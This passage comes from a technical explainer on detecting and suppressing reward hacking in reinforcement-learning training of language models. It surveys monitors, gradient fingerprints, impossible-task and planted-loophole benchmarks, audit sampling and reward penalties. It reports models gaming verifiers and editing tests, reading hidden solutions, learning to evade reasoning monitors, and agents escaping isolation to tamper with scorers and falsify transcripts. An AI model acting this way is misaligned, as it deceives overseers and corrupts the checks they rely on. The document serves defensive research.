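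Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in training and compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning. They measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of hacks caught. In one mathematics experiment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, TRACE came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

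The labels came from counterfactual tests. The researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and labelled a response a hack if the policy then failed. For faulty verifiers, they checked the response again with the fault removed. These labels are much more objective than a reader's opinion, but only someone who already knows the loophole can produce them. TRACE does not require that knowledge. When the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and had a language model compare the groups, the model correctly identified the problem number as the leak.

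TRACE uses only the policy, its responses and additional calls to the verifier, and the proof by Moya and colleagues covers all of these. It can succeed because it assumes that hacks are easier than honest solutions, and it fails when they are not. A policy that knows the answer to an easy problem but keeps writing will also pass early without hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can encourage such overthinking and raise TRACE scores generally. They suggest correcting for this by measuring the increase on problems without loopholes, but they did not test the correction.

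With this threshold, TRACE misses hacking if the policy was already hacking before training, because the policy's normal score is then too high. TRACE also cannot analyse a policy that writes no reasoning, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which learned to skip its reasoning when the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

Transcript monitors did better when the hack itself took some work. If the leaked answer appeared as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the policy had to write out the steps, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could recognise them. Using both methods makes sense because each is strongest on hacks the other tends to miss.

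### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking in the gradients. Their method, GRIFT, assumes that solving a problem and exploiting a loophole involve different computations, even if the text looks similar.

For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that would make the response more likely given its prompt. It takes this gradient only for small sets of parameters added to the five layers that change the model's internal representation most. GRIFT then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scales it to length 1 to get the response's fingerprint. The fingerprint reflects only the gradient's direction, which fits the earlier finding that the gradient norm cannot distinguish learning from hacking.

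GRIFT then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. If d_H is a fingerprint's squared distance from the centre of the hacking cluster and d_N its squared distance from the centre of the other, the response's score is

**hack score = e^(−d_H) / (e^(−d_H) + e^(−d_N))**

A fingerprint with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.65. But the fingerprints do not show which cluster contains the hacks. Swapping the names of the clusters leaves every fingerprint unchanged, just as swapping correct responses and hacks left the record unchanged in the proof. GRIFT gets this information from a strong language model, which stands in for a human expert and reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster.

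The table gives approximate F1 scores from the comparison. AR-LSAT is a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The mathematics and programming tests use the same kind of leaked answers as the TRACE experiments.

| Task | Transcript monitor | TRACE | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (AR-LSAT) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Programming | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Mathematics, early in training | at most 43% | at most 53% | 75% at step 10 |

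F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common the hacks are. A rule that flags every response has an F1 of 67% if half are hacks, and 88% if 78% are. Hacks reached 78% of responses by step 30 of the AR-LSAT run, so a score near 80% late in that run may be no better than flagging everything. The mathematics result is more useful because it comes from a stage when a developer could still intervene.

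The labels for mathematics and programming again came from counterfactual tests. For AR-LSAT, GPT-5 read each response and labelled it a hack if the chosen option was right but the reasoning was unsound. This definition includes lucky guesses, which the verifier correctly accepts. Because GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the text, the AR-LSAT result cannot show that gradients contain evidence that the text lacks. It may show only that the weaker model used as the transcript monitor is worse than GPT-5 at spotting unsound reasoning.

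In the experiments, the expert model reliably identified the more honest cluster, but that cluster could still contain many hacks. At step 150 of the programming run, the model judged all the central examples of one cluster to be honest. In counterfactual tests, 55% of the responses in that cluster were honest, compared with 8.5% in the other.

GRIFT's accuracy also drops once more than 90% of responses are hacks, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. Like GRPO, it depends on differences between responses and has little to compare when nearly all of them are hacks. It is also slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report that it takes 2.8 minutes per response, and at that rate a batch of 512 rollouts would take about a day. If that figure is right, GRIFT is better suited to checking a sample of rollouts than every one.

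### Jumps in reward, length and entropy

Developers often watch the training curves for simpler signs, most obviously a sudden jump in reward, since a policy that finds an easy loophole can improve very quickly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues varied how hard the leaked answer was to use. With a plain answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took longer when the answer was hidden behind one, two or three steps of calculation, but the reward still approached the maximum in every case. A slow, steady rise in reward can therefore also come from hacking.

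Reward can also jump because the policy has improved, for example by quickly learning to finish within the length limit and write its answer in the expected format.

Response length is no more reliable. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that response length and KL divergence from the starting model changed in similar ways whether or not the policy hacked. Wang, Pham and colleagues found no clear difference between hacks and other responses in character, word or sentence counts, or in gradient norm. Length can also collapse when every rewarded answer is correct, as in the earlier geometry experiment, where lucky guesses earned the reward. That is a training problem worth catching, but it counts as hacking only if the task requires reasoning as well as a correct answer.

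Entropy falls whenever the policy becomes more certain, whether it has converged on a correct program or a lookup table, so Wang's early-warning rule did not use entropy alone. A rising share of all-pass groups is also ambiguous because it can happen in either case.

These curves are still useful for deciding when to look at the responses. A jump in reward is easy to detect, and reading twenty accepted rollouts from before and after it may show whether the model is gaming the reward. But the absence of a jump is not evidence that the reward is sound.

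### When the policy learns to evade the monitor

Using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward can teach a policy to hide its hacking rather than stop, as Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same if developers penalise high TRACE scores, though they have not tested this. The policy could learn hacks that work only after its full reasoning, which would keep the score low.

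The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The model's written reasoning therefore gives a monitor less evidence of misbehaviour, but this does not mean that the model misbehaves more often.

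OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

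None of this shows that training against a monitor caused the decrease, and OpenAI describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all.

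Less informative reasoning would affect some monitors more than others. On a sample of 800 responses, Quan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.977 for Qwen 3.5 Flash with complete transcripts, 0.950 without the reasoning, and 0.645 with only the task and the reasoning. The last figure may be lower because some responses contained little marked reasoning, but the small drop when the reasoning was removed suggests that most of these hacks were visible in what the model did. For example, a replaced test function is still in the submitted code even if the policy never mentions it. TRACE would be more vulnerable, because a policy that works out honest answers before writing its reasoning would also pass early, and TRACE would wrongly classify it as hacking.

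## Which evaluations show that a reward is being gamed?

An evaluation exposes gaming only if it rejects some of the hacks that the training verifier accepts. Developers often test a model on problems held out of training to check whether it has memorised answers. A hack such as replacing the test function works equally well on these problems, so if the same verifier scores them, the score rises as the model learns the hack. As Moya and colleagues proved for the training record, more verdicts from one verifier cannot show which of the responses it accepts are correct.

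Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 held-out programming problems before and after training. It solves 300 before and 250 after, while its hacks increase from 20 to 600.

| Who scores the held-out problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The training verifier | 32% | 85% |
| A second check that accepts half of the hacks | 31% | 55% |
| A check that rejects every hack | 30% | 25% |

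The middle row is a warning about checks that differ only partly from the training verifier. The score rises by 24 points although the policy has become worse at the task. The gap between the two checks is more informative than either score. If C is the share of correct responses, H the share of hacks, f the fraction of correct responses that the second check wrongly rejects, and m the fraction of hacks that it accepts, then

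**gap = f × C + (1 − m) × H**

In the middle row, the gap grows from 1 point to 30. But a gap can also grow without gaming. If the second check wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses, the gap for an honest policy grows from 3 points when it solves 30% of the problems to 6 points when it solves 60%. Someone therefore has to look at the responses on which the checks disagree to tell whether the reward is being gamed.

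### Stronger tests on the same responses

The most direct evaluation runs tests that the policy has never seen on responses that the training verifier has already scored. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 30 programming tasks for coding agents, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and, on average, 59 visible tests that each exercise one feature. Another 93 hidden tests combine the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests cover joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

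The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden test results was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on its search method. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but submitted a 2,900-line program that looked up the visible test inputs in a table.

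Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which fits the formal definition but groups lookup tables with genuine solutions that have bugs. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the program passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only 77% of tests that combine five features, an 18-point gap without any attempt to exploit the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with ordinary mistakes causing much of the gap. Khalifa and colleagues warn for the same reason that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking.

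The stronger tests can also be wrong. In Zhang's experiment, only about half of the rewarded programs that failed them had confirmed bugs. The stronger set also did not include all the original tests, and on 313 of 378 problems the two sets had no test in common. A program can therefore pass the stronger set and still fail one of the three original tests, so running both is safer.

### Equivalent tasks with different details

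Changing details that make no difference to a correct answer can also expose a hack. Helff and colleagues do this with Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, in which their stricter verifier renames the trains. The method scores the same answer under both sets of names and counts it as a shortcut if it passes only with the original ones.

The two scores can differ widely. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for 3% and gave shortcuts for another 74% (184 tasks), so its accuracy under the ordinary verifier would have been about 77%. Olmo 3 32B, an open model, gave no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained for longer with the same kind of RLVR, gave 13. A developer who ran the test on successive checkpoints could notice such a change while shortcuts were still rare.

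Developers could adapt the idea to other verifiers. In the LeetCode environment, the grader could call its test function by a random name, so that a response's own `run_tests()` would no longer replace it. For the function that counts days between dates, the lookup table would fail on three new dates.

Each change reveals only the hacks that depend on the detail it alters. A response could pick out each eastbound train by its unusual combination of colours and loads. This response would pass whatever names were used, even though it states no general rule. An evaluation would need new trains that follow the same hidden rule to expose it. All the evidence for the method comes from these train puzzles, where it is easy to guarantee that the two versions are equivalent.

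### Tasks that no honest response can pass

If no honest response can pass a test, any response that passes is dishonest, and nobody has to judge it case by case. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one variant, it changed a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3, and in the other, it added a second test that requires a different result for the same input. The instructions told agents to stop and report any faulty test instead of writing code to pass it.

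For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program. Both programs should fail, so the researchers discarded tasks where either one passed, which removed 8.8% of single-value tasks and 3.4% of contradictory tasks. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of ImpossibleBench's single-value tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or returned objects that compare as equal to anything. Some wrote code that counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which hacked 78% to 100% of the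 impossible tasks.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, it fell from 54% to 9% when the agent could end the attempt by asking for human help. A high rate means that the model will cheat under a given prompt when it cannot pass any other way, but it does not measure how often the model cheats on problems it could solve.

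Impossible tasks belong in the evaluation, not the training set. In training, a policy that doesn't hack would produce only all-fail groups on these tasks, and the first hack would get the largest possible advantage. Training sets can contain impossible tasks by accident, so a prompt that suddenly starts to pass after hundreds of failures is worth inspecting.

### Planted loopholes

Planted loopholes let developers count hacks automatically on tasks that also have an honest solution. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added such loopholes to TextArena, a collection of text games, and released the result as Hack-Verifiable TextArena. An agent playing Wordle, for example, can also browse a small file system where one file contains the secret word. A program records a hack if the agent opens that file. Other loopholes include a bug in the game's source code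 and files that let the agent read or change an opponent's instructions.

Twelve models each played 21 games in series of three. They used a loophole in 17.2% of series on average across the four kinds of loophole, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one loophole was a poor predictor of its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the solution file in only 10%. Most models also hacked more when the researchers made the games harder.

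*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. Each task has a folder called `admin` that contains the reference solution and the tests, and the operating system logs any access to them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed these files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
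| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning mentioned a possible vulnerability without describing it. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know their loopholes in advance. Each percentage comes from one run per task, so the margin of error in that column is roughly 7 to 10 points and the order of the first three models means little.

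They call the rates a lower bound, since hacks that nobody planted do not appear in the log. But the rates can also be too high, because an agent may open the files out of curiosity and then do the work itself. A note in the folder describes the files but does not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, reported this to the user, and offered to redo the task without them.

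Evaluations of this kind also give conflicting results. The four models that hacked at least 78% of ImpossibleBench hacked at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark for coding agents. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but had the lowest hacking rate on ImpossibleBench. These results show no sign of a single propensity to hack that one benchmark could measure, so developers will probably learn most from loopholes that resemble the weak points of their own training environment.

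### People who read responses

Every method so far requires someone to guess where a hack might be. A person who reads accepted responses can notice a hack that nobody foresaw, such as the answer that there are −115,200 ways to arrange seven books. Readers are much less reliable when a wrong program looks like an honest attempt. It helps to write down what counts as a hack before reading, as Zhang did for the audit of wrong programs, and to run any doubtful program on new inputs.

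Reading is also slow. At three minutes each, 149 responses take about seven and a half hours. A sensible approach is to have a stronger verifier check a large sample and people read a small part of it, including some responses that both verifiers accepted.

### How many responses to audit

Suppose a fraction q of the accepted rollouts are hacks, and an auditor checks n of them at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find at least one hack with 95% probability, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

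**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)**

| Hacked share of accepted rollouts | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If n audits find no hacks, the same formula puts the 95% upper bound on the hacked share at about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 149 clean audits, the share could still be 2%, and after 20 it could be about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). These figures assume that the auditor recognises every hack. An auditor who recognises only 70% of them needs 213 audits instead of 149 to find a 2% share.

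The sample should come from accepted rollouts because a rejected one cannot be a hack, which is why Khalifa and colleagues measure hacking only among passing solutions. If the verifier accepts 30% of rollouts and 2% of those are hacks, hacks make up 0.6% of all rollouts, and an auditor who samples from all rollouts needs 498 audits. A separate, smaller sample of rejected rollouts is also worth auditing because it can reveal a parser that rejects correct answers.

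The auditor should also draw one rollout from each of many prompts rather than whole groups. Suppose the policy hacks every time on 2% of the prompts and never on the others. Nineteen complete groups of eight, all accepted, contain 152 rollouts but cover only 19 prompts, so the chance that they include a hack is 32%, compared with 95% for 152 accepted rollouts from different prompts. Checking rollouts that look suspicious, for instance because a transcript monitor flagged them, may uncover a hack sooner, but the 3/n bound holds only for a random sample.

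One audit at the start or end of training is not enough, because hacking can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. When 0.1% of samples are hacked, an audit of 149 samples has a 14% chance of finding one. When 20% are hacked, an audit of 14 samples has a 96% chance. In the training run of Helff and colleagues, a clean audit at step 200 would have given no warning of the shortcuts that spread after step 250.

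### A schedule for one training run

The first evaluation should come before the policy trains against the verifier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes fuzzing the verifier at this stage, which means feeding it many faulty responses to see which it accepts. Obvious candidates are empty programs, constant answers, printed success messages and replaced test functions. If the policy has first imitated worked examples, the developer should check those for hacks too, since hacks in 1.2% of the examples were enough to start the hacking in Countdown-Code.

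The next step is to find which prompts have weak tests. Zhang sampled 16 responses to each problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted where training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weak tests are common enough to justify this check, since Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks in two public benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution. The untrained model's responses also give a baseline for the gap between the two verifiers.

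During training, an evaluation every 20 steps or so would fit the speed of the known cases. In the LeetCode environment, hacks rose from 24% to 53% of rollouts in 40 steps. At each checkpoint, the developer can

- run the stronger verifier on at least 149 accepted rollouts from recent steps, and have people read about 30 of them;
- score a fixed set of held-out problems with both verifiers;
- give the policy a few dozen impossible tasks in the same format as the training prompts;
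- record the shares of all-pass and all-fail groups alongside these results.

For measurement, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* labels every training rollout with its strong verifier. This is practical only if the verifier takes few resources to run.

Before release, the developer should repeat the evaluation with tests that were not used in any earlier decision. Picking the checkpoint with the best hidden score starts to optimise against the hidden tests, so that score will overstate the checkpoint's performance. At this stage the developer should also run 299 or more audits, test with planted loopholes, and try several wordings of the prompt, because the wording strongly changed GPT-5's behaviour.

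No study has established how large a gap should stop a run, so any threshold is a judgement. A workable measure of the gap is the acceptance rate times the share of audited responses that are wrong, which equals the training pass rate minus audited correctness. With 70% acceptance and 5% of audited responses wrong, the gap is 3.5 points. A reasonable rule is to pause if the gap grows by 10 points over its value before training. With the same acceptance rate and 149 audits each time, the standard error of the change is about 2.6 points, so chance would rarely trigger the rule.

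The rule checks whether the gap grows, because a constant gap can be harmless. It would probably have let Zhang's runs continue, because the share of wrong programs stayed level. It would have stopped Helff and colleagues' run soon after step 250. But it needs a second condition for policies that start with a large gap. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, the model that copied wrong hints had a gap of 39 points before GRPO began, which is reason enough not to start training with that verifier.

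Two other findings justify a pause, whatever the size of the gap. Audited correctness may fall at two checkpoints in a row while the training reward rises, or an audit may confirm even one hack that would work on many prompts, such as replacing a test function. Reusable hacks tend to spread, and training on until the gap grows would reinforce them.

### When agents game the evaluation

A policy that has learned to exploit one scoring program may try the same on the next. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, encountered this when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal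 a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Scoring an attempt with detected cheating as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes it could. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three methods also count undetected cheating as success. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

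In July 2026, OpenAI evaluated agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company behind TRL. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

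Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they could already have passed a simple check. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that transcript check. The agents still looked for ways to replace the target program, tamper with the scorer and falsify their own transcripts.

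About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent disguised the command it actually ran. Evaluations of agents with tools therefore need a scorer and a log that the agents cannot access, and tests with impossible tasks need especially strong isolation. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

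## What can be done once gaming has been found?

A developer who has confirmed a hack should stop the run and repair the verifier, because every further update can reinforce the hack. The repair is often small, such as giving the LeetCode test function a random name. In Countdown-Code, the grader could check the expression against the original target instead of the one the policy returns. A good way to test the repair is to run the new verifier on the audited responses, where it should reject all the hacks and still accept the correct responses.

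Repairing the verifier changes the rewards but not the policy. If the policy now hacks in every rollout, a group of sixteen rollouts that all passed under the old verifier will all fail under the repaired one, and the advantages will still be zero. The policy can recover only if an honest attempt sometimes succeeds. If 1% of its rollouts are honest attempts and 35% of those succeed, only about 5% of groups of sixteen contain a pass. At an earlier checkpoint where 75% of rollouts are honest attempts, with the same success rate, 99% of groups contain a pass.

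The same argument favors returning to an earlier checkpoint, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* supports it indirectly. One of its audit methods, with a budget of a fifth of the accepted rollouts, cut hacking to below 0.3% in two LeetCode runs that started from step 80, where 24% of rollouts were hacks. In a pilot that started from step 120, the same method and budget left hacking at 31%.

The developer can return to the last checkpoint at which audits found few or no hacks, but a model that rarely hacks may still have learned how. The Countdown-Code models hardly hacked after their supervised stage, although they had already learned how from the 1.2% of examples that contained hacks. In such a case, the developer should also remove the hacks from the examples and repeat that stage. Beigi and colleagues found that repairing the reward may not remove the ability to hack.

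A repaired verifier can also keep rewarding the behavior used in the hack, because a correct program still passes if it includes a useless test function. By the end of an unaudited LeetCode run, 98% of responses defined their own test function, including every response that solved the problem.

The closest experiment to repairing the verifier is a full audit that gives each hack the reward of an ordinary failure, since this produces the same rewards as a repaired verifier. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports three such runs from step 80. In the last ten of their 40 steps, 21%, 1% and 8% of rollouts were still hacks by the old verifier's standard, and 43%, 2% and 15% still defined their own tests.

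### The reward for a caught hack

If the reliable check takes too much compute to run on every rollout, the developer can keep the weak verifier, audit some of the rollouts it accepts, and lower the reward for any hacks the audit catches. Giving these hacks the same reward as an ordinary failure can be too mild a penalty.

In the LeetCode environment, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure earns 0.5. A group of four successful hacks and twelve failures has a mean reward of 1.25 and an unbiased standard deviation of 1.34, so each hack gets an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If an audit catches all four hacks and scores them as failures, all sixteen rewards are 0.5 and every advantage is zero. The group then pushes the policy neither towards the hack nor away from it.

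*Audit Where Hacks Pay* proposes a reflected penalty instead:

**reward of a caught hack = 2b − a**

Setting the reward for a hack to −2.5 puts it as far below b as a is above it. The mean falls to −0.25 and the standard deviation stays at 1.34, so every advantage changes sign, to −1.68 for each hack and +0.56 for each failure.

| Group of 16, all passes audited | Rollout | No correction | Caught hacks get 0.5 | Caught hacks get −2.5 |
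|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hacks, 12 failures | Hack | +1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
| | Failure | −0.56 | 0 | +0.56 |
| 4 hacks, 4 correct, 8 failures | Hack | +0.97 | −0.56 | −1.37 |
| | Correct | +0.97 | +1.68 | +1.37 |
| | Failure | −0.97 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 16 hacks | Hack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving hacks the ordinary failure reward works when the group also contains correct programs, because the hacks then fall below the mean. In a group of only hacks and failures, the reflected penalty turns the policy away from the hack by making twelve failed programs more likely. The policy therefore learns from this group to stop hacking, but not how to solve the problem.

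If all sixteen rollouts in a group are caught hacking, changing the penalty doesn't help, because they all still get the same reward and the group has zero variance.

With standard-deviation normalisation, the size of the penalty barely matters in a group of only hacks and failures. Any reward for the hack below b reverses the advantages, and any reward above b leaves them almost unchanged. Cutting a hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.0 therefore achieves nothing in such a group, because the hack's advantage is still +1.68. Without division by the standard deviation, the size does matter. A reward of −0.25 is a quarter as far below b as −2.5 is, so it reverses the advantages at a quarter of their original strength.

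The difference also appeared in training. In three LeetCode runs with a full audit and the reflected penalty, hacks had disappeared by the last ten steps, and at most 0.12% of responses defined their own tests.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

A developer with a limited budget also has to choose which rollouts to audit. A hack gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass, so catching one there changes the update most. Suppose the only pass in a group of sixteen is a hack. Auditing it changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, a difference of 7.5. In a group of fifteen hacks and one failure, auditing all the hacks changes each one's advantage from +0.25 to −0.25. The total change is again 7.5, but it takes fifteen audits.

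*Audit Where Hacks Pay* therefore sorts the groups in each batch by their number of passes and, starting with the group that has the fewest, audits every pass in one group after another until it has used the budget. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12 passes, and the budget is a third of the 24 passes, or eight audits. The first three groups use seven audits. Auditing the next group would take five, but only one is left, so the program audits that group with a probability of one in five, which keeps the average number of audits at eight.

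The table compares this order with random audits in LeetCode. Every method could audit a third of the accepted rollouts and assigned −2.5 to each hack it caught. The middle column gives the share of hacks in the last ten of 40 steps.

| What the program audited | Hacks late in training, by run | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Single accepted rollouts at random | 46%, 50%, 56% | about 2,650 |
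| Whole groups in random order | 36%, 52%, 45% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0%, 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

The number of audits fell as the hacks did because the audit budget is a share of the accepted rollouts. The low-pass groups also contained more hacks at the start. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of audits in these groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

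Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first works only if a caught hack earns less than an ordinary failure. In single runs that audited eight such groups at each step, the hacking rate late in training was 46% when caught hacks earned the same reward as ordinary failures and 0.04% when they earned −2.5.

Removing the hacks did not make the LeetCode policies measurably better at programming. Accuracy on held-out problems was about the same whether the program audited low-pass groups first or audited groups in random order, because the policies that kept hacking still included a correct solution in many responses.

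In Countdown-Code, auditing low-pass groups first nearly eliminated hacking with 28% of the labels that a full audit needed. It also improved accuracy. The one run that audited groups in random order ended with 50% hacks and answered 5 percentage points fewer held-out problems correctly. In three pairs of runs, held-out accuracy with low-pass groups audited first stayed within about two percentage points of the full audit's.

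An alternative is to audit at random and enlarge the penalty to make up for the hacks the audit misses. In Countdown-Code, with 28% of accepted rollouts audited, a caught hack then earns −5.94 instead of −0.8. Without standard-deviation normalisation, the average update equals that of a full audit. Random auditing also suppressed hacking, but held-out accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than with low-pass audits. The researchers attribute this loss to the randomness of the updates, since a full audit has the same average update and lost almost no accuracy.

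The low-pass method needs a minimum audit budget. When only a tenth of accepted rollouts were audited, the hacking rate late in LeetCode training was 40% in one run and 45% in another. A much heavier penalty of −11.5 suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, but then it rose again.

A developer can estimate in advance whether a plan is strong enough to eliminate hacking. The researchers took about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, added up the advantages that hacks would receive under the plan, and predicted that hacking would disappear if the total was negative. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 runs for which they had been recorded beforehand.

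All of these runs lasted only 40 steps and used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The strong verifier was also assumed to make no mistakes. If it misses some kinds of hack, the penalty will push the policy towards those, and the audit will not detect them.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards alone and correct the gradient instead. Audited hacks give an estimate of the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make hacks more likely. Moving the opposite way reduces hacking, but it may also make correct responses less likely, since both kinds of response use the same parameters. Projected audit correction therefore first removes the part of this direction that lies along the reward gradient:

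**correction = −λ × (gradient of the hack probability, minus its component along the reward gradient)**

Removing the correction's component along the reward gradient leaves a direction at right angles to that gradient, so a small step in that direction does not change the acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability that the step removes from hacks must go to correct responses.

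Suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is (3, 0) and the gradient of the hack probability is (2, 1). The projection removes the first component of the hack-probability gradient and leaves (0, 1). The table shows how fast each probability changes at that moment, in arbitrary units.

| Correction | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| Projected, λ = 4 | +2 | +7 | +9 |
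| Projected, λ = 8 | −2 | +11 | +9 |
| Not projected, λ = 4 | −14 | −1 | −15 |

The projected correction protects correct responses, but hacks keep increasing unless λ is large enough. The unprojected correction suppresses hacks much more strongly, but it also suppresses some correct responses.

The published test used the small digit-replacement task with the wrong hints, where plain GRPO ended with 2.2% correct responses. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the program audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. These are averages over five runs. The task suits the method because it has only one kind of hack and the model could already give correct answers about 30% of the time.

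Correction with the projection did badly in the one Countdown-Code run that *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports. The original rule wrecked the policy within one step, so the researchers adapted the projection to their optimiser, which means the theoretical guarantees no longer apply. Hacking still rose to 65% with 28% of accepted rollouts audited. Without the projection, hacking reached 15%, but only 26% of responses were correct, compared with 43% for low-pass audits. The researchers point out that the weak reward reinforces hacks at every step, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing this reinforcement. A larger λ or more audits might have helped, but one run is not enough to tell.

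### KL penalties and gradient regularisation

Other methods need no audit labels during training. The training record alone is not enough to identify hacks, so each method must assume something about how hacks differ from correct responses.

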